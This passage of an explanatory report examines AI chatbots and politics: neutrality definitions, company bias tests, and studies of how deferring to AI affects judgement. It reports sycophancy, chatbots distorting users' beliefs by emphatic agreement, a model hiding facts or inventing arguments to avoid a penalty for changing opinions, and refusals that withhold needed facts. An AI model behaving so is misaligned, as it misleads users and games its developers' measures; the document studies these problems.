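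| Measurement | More uniform | More divided | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the answers that left- and right-leaning users get | Small | Large | Large |
| Gap between the camps' average opinions | Shrinks | Grows | Grows |
| Spread of opinion within each camp | Shrinks | Stays the same or grows | Shrinks |

Average scores can mislead auditors of chatbots in the same way. Timoneda gives the example of three systems that all average 5 on a ten-point abortion scale. One refuses every question, one always gives a balanced answer, and one gives liberals pro-choice answers and conservatives pro-life ones. Only the third would divide people, and auditors would have to compare the answers given to different users to detect it.

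Even that comparison covers only the chatbots' answers. To measure the effect on people, researchers could randomly select some users to have memory turned off for several months, randomly assign others to different chatbots, and survey everyone's opinions before and after. Random assignment matters because people who choose Grok may already differ from people who choose Claude. Researchers should also ask how people feel about the other side, since the Reddit results suggest that opinions and hostility can move in opposite directions.

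## What would it mean for an AI to be politically neutral?

Researchers and companies use competing definitions of political neutrality. For disputes about values, a promising test is whether people on opposing sides approve of the same answer, and one large study found that they often do. But on questions of fact, a false answer could pass this test.

Suppose a user asks whether the United States should raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. Seven definitions of neutrality would require different things of the chatbot:

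| Definition | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to discuss the question |
| No effect on beliefs | Leave the user's opinion where it was |
| Equal space | Write as much for the rise as against it |
| Weight by sources | Give each view the prominence it has in reliable sources |
| Equal treatment of opposite requests | Help a supporter and an opponent equally well |
| Coverage | Include every reasonable view |
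| Maximum equal approval | Find the answer that both sides approve of equally, at the highest level possible |

### Saying nothing, or changing nothing

A refusal keeps the chatbot from arguing for either side and is easy for users to recognise, but it also withholds facts people need. Fisher, Appel and colleagues warn in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that refusals could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. They add that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. The federal minimum wage stays at $7.25 unless Congress acts, so a chatbot that never discusses it may help those who want to keep it there.

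A chatbot could instead offer a related fact without answering. If asked how much of a budget should go to schools, it might say that schools currently get 30%. Fisher and colleagues call this *avoidance* and point out that some readers will take the current figure as a recommendation.

Stray argues that a chatbot would have to hide relevant facts if being neutral meant leaving opinions unchanged, though this idea of neutrality is more attractive because it seems to keep machines out of politics altogether. Suppose some opponents of raising the minimum wage believe it already goes up with prices every year, and one in ten of them would change sides on learning that it has been $7.25 since 2009. If the developer penalises the model for every change of opinion, the model can avoid the penalty by leaving the fact out, or by mentioning it and adding an argument that cancels its effect. Adding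 the argument may be honest if the other side has an equally good one. If it doesn't, the model has to make a weak argument sound strong, or invent one.

Stray compares this to a known problem in robotics. A robot that loses points for any change in its surroundings will avoid knocking things over, but it will also try to stop people from moving them.

A shift in opinion therefore does not prove bias. Stray describes a 2024 experiment in which conversations with chatbots raised people's intention to vote for Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. The researchers had told the chatbots to include their own "subjective thoughts". To judge whether the shift was a fault, we would need to know why people changed their minds, and in particular whether the chatbots left out something important.

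### Equal space and false balance

Giving both sides equal space works reasonably well for the minimum-wage question, because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about how to weigh higher pay against lost jobs. It works badly when the evidence clearly favours one answer. If a user asks whether human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, giving one paragraph to "yes" and one to "no" would wrongly suggest that the evidence is evenly split.

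To avoid false balance, a developer has to decide which questions are contested, and people disagree about that too. Fisher and colleagues asked several models opinion questions based on 48 statements from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers had decided that models should answer these directly, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 69% of its replies. Presenting several views on slavery would be false balance, but the declaration also includes a right to fair pay, and a question about that comes close to the minimum-wage debate, where presenting several views seems appropriate.

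Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy avoids much false balance by giving significant views space in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. Vlahos and colleagues condensed the policy into eight points for the AI judges that rated politicians' articles. Among other things, a neutral article distinguishes facts from opinions, does not exaggerate fringe views and does not state seriously contested claims as facts. A chatbot that followed the policy would give the "no" side on global warming little or no space. On the minimum wage, it would report the main estimates of job losses and how much research supports each.

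But the dispute then moves to the choice of sources. A chatbot that relies on economics journals may say more about employment, while one that relies on newspapers may say more about families struggling with rent. Vlahos and colleagues cite research that traces bias in Wikipedia to its editors, who are mostly Western, young, white and male, and to sources whose authors are often similar. Counting sources also can't settle a dispute about values. Even if most published writers favour a rise, the public may weigh the same facts differently.

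### Treating opposite requests alike

AI companies mostly test neutrality by comparing how a model responds to users on opposite sides. One user might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of a $15 minimum wage and another for an essay against it. If the first gets three detailed paragraphs and the second gets a few bullet points, the model has treated them unequally, even if both responses are accurate.

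Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. The tasks include essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses on three measures:

- Even-handedness: whether both users get similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- Opposing perspectives: whether a response acknowledges the other side.
- Refusals: whether the model declines the task.

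Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, the two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89%, and Llama 4 only 66%. The comparison is not quite fair, because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their companies' standing instructions but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Claude's instructions tell it to be even-handed. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and its refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. These scores are so close to the maximum that the test can no longer measure much further improvement.

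The scores also depend on the grader. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness in 92% of cases, while human graders in a similar test agreed with each other in only 85%. Anthropic concludes that models are more consistent than people. But two models can agree because they make the same mistakes, and their disagreements can be substantive. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The two graders differed most over Llama 4.

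OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions. OpenAI wrote five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. On border policy, one question complains of "racist border militarization" and another says that the country "is being invaded". OpenAI accepts that a model may mirror the user's tone, but wants its facts, reasoning and coverage to stay neutral whatever the wording. A grading model looked for five faults:

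- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side selectively
- refusing without a good reason

The overall score runs from 0 (no bias) to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. OpenAI's examples of objective answers also scored above zero. Neutral and mildly slanted questions led to little bias, while charged questions led to more, especially charged liberal ones.

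OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses, including recipes and computer code, show signs of political bias. If 1% of responses are political, up to 1% of those could show bias under this estimate. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, 0.01% would be about 1.8 million responses a week.

An AI can treat both sides equally and still give each user a one-sided answer. In Anthropic's 2025 test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 35% of its responses. Leaving them out is reasonable when a user asks for a persuasive essay, but a supporter and an opponent could each read a well-written case for what they already believe.

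The more serious objection is that some opposite requests don't deserve equal treatment. Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election, and another asks for one arguing that it did not. To give both essays equally strong evidence, the chatbot would have to invent evidence for the first or leave some out of the second. Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate on every topic, but a developer who trained a model only to be even-handed would encourage false balance.

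### Covering every reasonable view

Most political questions have more than two answers. On the minimum wage, some people want $15 everywhere, some want a different figure for each region, some would leave it to the states and some would abolish it. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measure how many such views an answer represents. They take the name from the "Overton window", the range of views that public debate treats as reasonable. For each question,

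coverage = views the answer represents ÷ distinct reasonable views

The OvertonScore is a model's average coverage across all the questions.

The researchers asked about 1,200 Americans to write their views on a few questions each from a set of 60. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how well answers from eight models represented their views, and voted on one another's statements. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as holding one view. An answer covers a view if the people who hold that view rate the answer at least 4 on average.

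The participants held six distinct views on gun control. An answer that represented only the call for stricter laws (held by 61% of participants) and a mixed position (held by 5%) would cover two of the six views, for a score of 0.33. The researchers also calculate a score that weights each view by its popularity, which would be about 0.66 for the same answer.

The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average. Coverage reached only 0.69 even when the researchers counted a view as covered if any of the eight models represented it. These models date from early 2025 or before, but a newer study suggests the problem persists. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models cover fewer views once they know what the user believes.

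An answer can mention many views and still make one of them sound best, so coverage and perceived neutrality can conflict. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation (r = −0.41) between how neutral models seemed to American raters and how many views the models covered. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most views on the political questions, although raters in the study by Westwood, Hall and Grimmer had placed it among the most slanted models.

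The main weakness of coverage as a goal is that it gives developers no reason to stop adding views. A chatbot that described every position on the minimum wage would give a long, tiring answer, and most readers might prefer a good account of the two or three main ones. Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable. That decision is especially important because the score is unweighted, so a view held by 5% of people counts as much as one held by 61%.

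### Maximum equal approval

To address these problems, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask people on each side what they think of a reply. Their paper, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, defines a neutral reply as the one with *maximum equal approval*.

Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' average approval of a reply y, from 0 to 1. First, discard every reply that is worse than some other reply for one side and no better for the other. The replies that remain form the *Pareto frontier*, on which one side can gain approval only if the other loses some. Then

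neutral reply = the reply on the frontier with the smallest |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

Suppose a chatbot could give three replies about the minimum wage:

| Reply | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the rise | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gives the best case for each side | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Says only that the issue is complicated | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

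Supporters and opponents like the vague reply equally, but both prefer the two-sided reply, so the vague reply is not on the frontier. The other two replies are on it, because supporters prefer the argument for the rise and opponents prefer the two-sided reply. The two sides differ less in how much they like the two-sided reply, so the rule selects it. Without the frontier, a chatbot could satisfy the rule with replies that both sides dislike equally.

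In theory, the frontier has exactly one best point. Stray and colleagues expect the frontier to be roughly continuous because a chatbot can vary its wording in countless small ways. If some replies on it favour one side and some favour the other, it must cross the line of equal approval. It can cross only once, because one side's approval always falls along the frontier as the other's rises.

Stray and colleagues base their definition on the purpose neutrality serves in conflict mediation, where a mediator has to keep the trust of both sides. They would rather have one information source that everyone trusts than separate sources for hostile camps. They also appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people should choose rules as if they did not know their own position in society. Someone who did not know which side of the wage debate they would be on would have no reason to give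 either side more weight.

Maximum equal approval also allows for replies that change people's minds. A participant in the team's study praised a reply on the minimum wage from Google's Gemini with the words "I didn't think of it that way before." That reply would count as a failure if the goal were to have no effect on beliefs.

### What 7,434 Americans approved of

To test the definition, Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues that divide Americans and depend mainly on values, including abortion, deportation and a $15 minimum wage. For each issue they adapted ten questions, almost all from real Reddit posts, with wording that ranged from strongly for to strongly against. Five models gave their default responses. GPT-5.4 also wrote a reply from each side's perspective and a balanced reply that gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs. This produced 1,600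 responses.

The 7,434 participants each stated their positions on four issues and rated one response per issue, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers scored their agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"). The resulting dataset is called PARETO. The table shows average approval from people on the more conservative and more liberal sides of each issue, and how often each type of response was the neutral one under the definition.

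| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Neutral response on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% of issues |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

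People who disagreed about an issue often approved of the same response. On every issue, at least one type of response scored above 0.60 with both sides. Balanced responses did best, with an average gap of less than 5% between the sides. People rated balanced responses almost as fair as ones that took their own side, and their approval was less than 10% lower, which suggests that a company could offer balanced answers without driving away many partisans.

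Balanced responses were less popular on some issues than the averages suggest. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced response than for one that took their side, and on police funding, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Some people objected to any mention of the other side, including one participant who wrote of school vouchers that there are "not two sides of this coin".

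Every model except Grok leaned liberal in its default responses. But Grok's scores, though nearly equal, were low, like those of the vague reply in the minimum-wage example. It reached the frontier on only one issue in 20. It also leaned liberal on abortion and conservative on deportation, which its near-equal averages don't show.

Emotionally charged questions lowered approval, which fits OpenAI's finding that such questions cause more bias. This matters because many tests use the careful wording of opinion polls, but users often don't.

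These results show only mild approval. A score of 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree", so the balanced responses fall just short of "agree" on average. Participants also rated each response on its own. Their stated willingness to use the AI again closely tracked their approval, but nobody had to choose between a balanced chatbot and one that agreed with them. A small difference in approval could matter more when people compare answers.

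The winning response also gave each side equal space and good arguments. The two definitions often lead to the same reply on disputes about values. They could differ more on questions of fact, which Stray and colleagues left out.

### Approval is not truth

Suppose a user asks whether human activity is the main cause of recent global warming. People who accept the science rate a plain "yes" at 0.85, and people who do not accept it rate that answer at 0.35. Both groups give 0.60 to a reply that scientists are evenly divided. Both replies are on the frontier, but the false one wins because the two groups rate it equally.

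Stray and colleagues recognize that approval is not the same as truth. They expect people to object to misleading arguments, which would lower approval of a false reply, but perhaps not by enough. If people who accept the science gave the false reply an approval of only 0.45, its gap would be 0.15, and it would still beat the plain "yes", whose gap is 0.50. The researchers cite evidence that partisan motives can help crowds check facts, but they leave the effect of their own rule on accuracy to future research.

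They also argue that most real controversies involve values. People who seem to disagree about a fact may really disagree about which sources to trust, and excluding a large group's view could drive that group away from democratic politics. These are good reasons for an AI to explain why people doubt a scientific finding, but not to misreport the finding.

A developer could reduce the danger by discarding inaccurate replies first and then applying the rule of maximum equal approval to the rest. Asked whether humans are causing global warming, the chatbot could say clearly that they are the main cause, explain how scientists know, and add that the choice between a carbon tax and other policies is a separate question. Sceptics might approve of that more than of a blunt "yes". Someone would still have to decide which replies are accurate, so the rule can't replace a standard of truth.

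### Who counts as a side?

Stray and colleagues used a common survey question to define two sides for each issue, rather than simply comparing Democrats with Republicans. Their data support that choice, because people's positions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with where they stood overall on the liberal–conservative scale. A reply that pleased both parties equally might therefore still favour one side on unions.

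Presenting two sides of an issue is not always enough. Dividing the minimum wage debate into supporters and opponents of a $15 federal rate would group people who want to leave the decision to the states with people who want no minimum wage at all. Wikipedia's editors also have to decide which views are too marginal to include, but a chatbot has to decide this for any question a user might ask. Stray and colleagues suggest that if an answer has room for *k* positions, it should represent the view of any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population, which is a quarter of the population if there is room for four.

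This rule selects views by how many people hold them, not by how good their arguments are. It could leave out a well-supported view that few people have heard of, and it would include a popular mistake.

Equal approval also gives a small side as much influence as a large one. Stray and colleagues think this protects minorities. Critics of formal equality argue that treating unequal groups alike preserves existing inequalities, and Stray and colleagues accept that it may sometimes be right to weight the sides unequally. But they note that people also disagree about which side has more power.

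The rule can also reward the side that is harder to please. In the minimum wage example, suppose that supporters of the rise distrust AI and rate every reply 0.25 lower. Their approval falls to 0.55 for the argument for the rise and to 0.45 for the two-sided reply. The gaps between supporters and opponents are now 0.15 and 0.23, so the rule favors the one-sided argument. If people knew that a company used this rule, they could gain influence by giving low ratings.

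Ranking each reply by the lower of its two scores would avoid the problem in this case, because the two-sided reply would get 0.45 and the one-sided reply 0.40. Stray and colleagues tried this on their data and found similar results, since the balanced responses already had nearly equal approval from both sides. The choice of method would matter more in a country where one side distrusted AI much more than the other.

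### Is full neutrality possible?

Fisher and colleagues argue that an AI cannot be politically neutral. Any definition of neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance of opposing views. The political centre is not neutral either, because moderates hold positions too. A chatbot that recommended an $11 minimum wage as a compromise between $7.25 and $15 would be taking a side against everyone who wants either figure. No one can fully verify neutrality, because a developer's intentions are hidden and the effects of an answer are uncertain.

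Neutrality also faces technical obstacles. Models pick up slants in training, and they vary their wording at random, so a model that is neutral on average may still give one user a slanted answer.

Some of these arguments prove less than they seem to. A chatbot that values tolerance is not neutral between tolerance and intolerance, but it can still be neutral between people who want a higher minimum wage and people who don't. Fisher and colleagues accept that a narrower neutrality may be possible if one grants such starting values. They also follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, which makes it worth improving even if no chatbot can be completely neutral.

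Fisher and colleagues therefore propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, including refusal, avoidance and the presentation of all reasonable views. Another is *uniform neutrality*, in which a chatbot gives everyone the same answer, whatever it knows about them. Under *reflective neutrality*, by contrast, it mirrors each user's own views. This stops a company from imposing one bias on everybody, but in practice it is hard to distinguish from sycophancy, and Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that it may reinforce people's biases.

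A chatbot could also be open about its slant. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would show a model's leanings on economic and social questions and their possible sources. Labels would help people choose between models, but the researchers note that biased models can still influence users who know about the bias.

Their last proposal is to achieve neutrality across the whole market, through many chatbots with different slants, much as a country can have both left-wing and right-wing newspapers. This conflicts with the aim of Stray and colleagues, who want at least some chatbots that people on all sides trust. A market of slanted chatbots would inform people well only if they consulted more than one. Someone who reads only one chatbot's case for a $15 minimum wage gains little from the existence of another that argues against it.

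## Does relying on AI for the truth weaken people's own judgement?

In short experiments, people who had taken answers from an AI often did worse once they no longer had it, and people who could consult one almost stopped saying "I don't know". Researchers have not shown that these effects last or that they extend to politics. Nobody can check more than a small part of what they believe, so relying on a source can show good judgement, but only if people have good reasons to trust it.

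### Thinking for oneself and trusting others

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people need to hear opposing views even when their own view is true. Someone who has never met a serious objection to a belief can't explain why it is right, and holds it as a "dead dogma". Mill also thought that people should hear objections from those who believe them. A chatbot can list the arguments against a higher minimum wage, but Mill might have doubted that its summary was a good substitute for talking to a shop owner worried about the increase.

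Some philosophers describe an even more demanding ideal of epistemic autonomy. In a definition by Sanford Goldberg that *Introduction: Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy* quotes, autonomous people judge on the basis of reasons they possess, understand and could explain if asked. Nobody can meet that standard for every belief. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, gives the example of believing that smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence for it. Most people rely on this kind of reason:

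B has good grounds for thinking that A has evidence for *p*.

Hardwig argues that a layperson can rationally believe an expert's claim, even though the layperson's reasons concern the expert's research and training and are not direct evidence for the claim. He also argues that people who insisted on working everything out for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. A layperson can ask other experts whether the first one is any good, but would then be relying on them too. People can still choose where to be independent. An economist might examine the research on wages closely and leave medical questions to a doctor.

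Hardwig adds that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. When a chatbot accurately reports an economist's estimate of job losses, that person is the economist, but if the chatbot invents the estimate, no one has evidence for it, and the user may see no difference.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the stronger objection that a language model has no internal means of checking claims and so cannot deserve trust. This seems too strong. A thermometer has no beliefs, yet people reasonably rely on one that has proved accurate. The better objection is that a chatbot's reliability varies by topic, so a voter can infer little about its knowledge of a local ballot from its good record on arithmetic.

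### When a source should replace your own judgement

Linda Zagzebski, a philosopher who wrote *Epistemic Authority* (2012), defends the *pre-emption thesis*. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises this as the view that an authority's word replaces, rather than adds to, a person's own weighing of the evidence. Zagzebski considers this compatible with autonomy because people must first judge for themselves that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working it out alone.

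Suppose you answer 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a source answers 90% correctly, and your errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, you will disagree on an average of 42, and the source will be right on 36 of those. If you always follow the source, you will be right 90% of the time. If you keep your own answer in a random half of the disagreements, that falls to 75%. Overriding the source helps only if you can tell which disagreements are its mistakes.

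Someone who has stopped weighing the evidence may not notice an absurd claim from the source, so sensible trust has to leave some room for doubt. Two voters might ask a chatbot for the registration deadline. One has found it accurate about dates before, knows that it is sometimes wrong, and checks with the election office because a wrong date could keep them from voting. The other would have believed any date. Only the second voter is deferring blindly, though both may end up with the correct answer.

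People find it hard to judge how far to trust a chatbot. Ghosh and colleagues describe users who spot a chatbot's errors in their own field and still believe it in fields they can't check. Nobody can establish how often a chatbot is right about questions of value, such as whether the minimum wage *ought* to rise, so Zagzebski's argument gives people little reason to defer to it on those questions, though they can still learn from its arguments.

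A chatbot can also limit people's reasoning by controlling what they see. Philosophers use the term *epistemic paternalism* for interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, in order to improve their beliefs. Alvin Goldman's 1991 example is a judge who keeps certain evidence from a jury because it might mislead them. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013) defends some interference on the grounds that people overestimate their own reasoning, and so see why others should take advice but not why they should take it themselves.

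This could justify a chatbot in leaving out a true but misleading statistic. But a judge excludes evidence under public rules, and the lawyers know what the jury is missing and can appeal. A chatbot's user usually doesn't know anything is missing. Goldman also thought it matters how much power the controller of the information has, which is a reason for extra caution when one company's model serves millions of people. In most cases the chatbot could give the statistic and explain why it misleads, which would protect the user without hiding anything.

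### 101 voters and one AI

Deferring to a reliable AI can make each person more accurate and the group less so. The argument comes from the *jury theorem* of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right when at least 51 people are:

P(majority right) = Σ (from k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k) ≈ 0.98

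Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 101. The majority does so well because individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

Now suppose everyone adopts the answer of one AI that is right 90% of the time. Each person improves from 60% to 90%, but the majority falls from 98% to 90%, because everyone now makes the same mistakes. Nobody is left to point them out, either. The result depends on how many people defer:

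| People who defer to the AI | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 5 | 99% |
| 21 | 93% |
| 51 or more | 90% |

If a few people defer to an AI, they help the group by bringing in better information. The group loses accuracy when so many defer that the others can no longer outvote the AI's errors. An AI could also help without replacing anyone's judgement, by teaching people to reason slightly better. If each person were then right 65% of the time and their errors stayed independent, the majority would be right about 99.9% of the time.

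The theorem assumes that the question has a right answer and only two options, and that people do better than chance. If each person were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 2% of the time. A vote on a $15 minimum wage fits the theorem badly, because it mixes a question about jobs with a choice between values.

The assumption of independence is even more doubtful. People already watch the same news, trust the same experts and repeat the same rumours. Suppose that on 15 of 100 questions, a misleading news story leaves each person only 20% likely to be right, while on the other 85 each person's chance is 67%. Individuals are still right about 60% of the time, but the majority is right on only about 85 questions, fewer than the AI. Whether deferring to the AI would hurt a real society therefore depends on how much people's errors already overlap. Consulting different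 companies' chatbots would restore only part of the lost independence if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Comparing AI with citizens' deliberation

A chatbot can change people's opinions by helping them reason or by bypassing their reasoning, and the size of the change doesn't show which. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing these changes with those in *deliberative polls*. In such a poll, researchers survey a representative sample of citizens before and after the citizens receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts.

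Hewitt and colleagues used four American deliberative polls from 2019 to 2023, which covered 65 proposals such as ranked-choice voting, a wealth tax and a monthly grant of $1,000 for every adult. They recruited 4,088 Americans and asked most of them to discuss one topic with one of six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A quarter of the participants talked about travel instead. The researchers did not instruct the chatbots to persuade. The policy conversations lasted about ten minutes on average.

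About 44% of those who discussed policy said the chatbot had changed their views. Across the proposals, average opinion shifts correlated positively with those in the deliberative polls, both on US politics (p = 0.02) and on rules for AI chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no such correlation in the travel group, so merely answering the questions twice or talking to a chatbot can't easily explain the result. The six models did not differ clearly in their influence.

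However, opinions did not converge after the AI conversations as they had in the polls. The standard deviation of opinion, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by about 0.1, whereas deliberation had reduced it by 0.13. The gap between Democrats and Republicans stayed about the same, whereas deliberation had narrowed it by 0.31 points. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, but they did not test this. The chatbots may not have caused the rise in spread, since it was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07).

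This test is attractive mainly because people can accept it without agreeing on which way opinions should move. Someone who opposes a wealth tax may still regard a balanced discussion as a fair way to change people's minds. A large mismatch would also give auditors a good reason to look at what a chatbot had told people.

A match with the polls is weaker evidence that the influence was legitimate. A chatbot could move opinions in the right direction by urging everyone to adopt the deliberators' conclusions, without anyone reasoning about them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that chatbots and deliberation may change opinions in different ways, and they advise against training models to match the polls. A correlation can also miss a constant bias. If a chatbot raised support for every proposal by an extra half point, the correlation with the polls would not change.

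Deliberation is an imperfect standard too. Someone has to choose the briefing materials, and a chatbot with better information might rightly move people in the opposite direction. Polls also go out of date, which is why the team left out immigration. The test would be more convincing if researchers also asked people to explain their new views and give the best argument against them, since Mill's concern was whether people understand their beliefs.

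### What happens when people take the AI's answer

Good judgement includes knowing when not to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

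In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time, compared with 6% and 3% when people could consult it. Across the experiments, among people with no money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it, so some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

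In a later experiment, financial incentives helped a little. Participants who gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one asked for advice less often and declined to answer 8% of the questions instead of 2%, but people without AI who faced the same payments declined 41%. Showing the AI's answer automatically, as search engines do with their AI summaries, had much the same effect as letting people request it.

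Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants were not sensibly relying on a good tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong, but the participants did not know that. People who have usually had good answers from chatbots have some reason to expect another, and little reason to be careful about film trivia. The experiments show how far an unreliable AI can mislead people, but not whether people would be as trusting about a ballot measure or would learn to doubt an AI that kept giving them wrong answers.

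People may also lose skills they no longer practise. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants access to GPT-5 while they solved problems, then removed it without warning and tested them on three more. In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% in the control group. But the team excluded weak participants in a way that may have exaggerated the gap, because some in the AI group could have avoided exclusion with the AI's help. A second experiment fixed this and found a smaller gap, 71% against 77%. In a third, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

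People who used the AI also skipped more of the final problems in the first and third experiments, though the difference in the second was not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues see this as a loss of persistence. In the second experiment, the harm was concentrated among the 61% who said they mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this doesn't prove that hints are safer, but the groups had performed similarly on a test beforehand.

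These experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately. The control group had also just practised a series of similar problems, so the gap may show that people who copy answers miss out on practice, not that AI damages abilities they already have. Missing that practice is still a problem for students. A voter who asks a chatbot to compare tax plans may likewise learn little about how to compare them, but the experiments didn't test anything like that.

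In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to examine 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, they mostly measured the *potential* for these outcomes.

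Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, making it the most common of the three kinds. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. The AI usually did this by emphatically agreeing with what users already believed, and rarely by inventing facts. About 5% of conversations on society and culture had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

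The team also found signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had actually adopted false beliefs, and signs in 0.018% that they had acted against their own values. Some regretted sending messages the AI had written. These figures are probably too low, because the transcripts don't show problems that users never noticed or never came back to mention.

Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as precise. Their classifier came within one severity level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so rating a moderate case as severe would still meet that standard. The study covers only Anthropic's chatbot, and two of its four authors work for Anthropic. It also doesn't compare the chatbot's advice with advice from friends, who may be just as quick to call someone's partner "toxic".

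In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. Approval was low where users seemed to regret their actions, but high where they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. People can't rate a chatbot lower for an error they haven't noticed, so training on such ratings may reward the most harmful kind of deference.

### Whose knowledge does the AI pass on?

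Even a careful user may rely on assumptions that someone else built into the model. Abiri and Towfigh think that training makes the majority's way of thinking the default, and they call the result "epistemic subordination". They argue that although a minority community can choose the books in its school library, it can't choose what a large AI model learned in training or afford to train a rival model. A religious school that adopts an AI-assisted curriculum may therefore import secular Western reasoning along with it.

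This danger is plausible, though the essay is a legal argument and offers no new measurements. Models perform worse in many languages than in English, but the size of the gap is unclear. The essay puts the best models' accuracy at about 70% in English and 40% in languages such as Swahili, while its footnote gives 80.7% in English and 57% in Yoruba. The essay also describes methods that weaken its claim that minorities have no alternative. In one, a large model draws on smaller models trained on the texts of particular communities.

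The opposing argument is that AI gives many people access to knowledge they would otherwise lack. Hardwig notes that people can't rationally defer to experts if they have no way of finding them. A chatbot can explain a court ruling in simple language to someone who can't afford a lawyer and, unlike a book, can answer follow-up questions. In the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who researched political topics with a chatbot learned roughly as much as those who used a search engine. The trial did not include people with poor access to information, who might gain more from a chatbot or be less able to notice its mistakes.

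Both arguments may be right about the same user. A Swahili speaker may learn a lot from a model that is weaker in Swahili than in English, and still absorb assumptions that few people nearby share. The outcome depends partly on how readily people defer to AI. A 2022 study by Kapania and colleagues found that users in India often treated AI judgements as correct and safe whatever the stakes, according to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026).

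### Designs that keep users thinking

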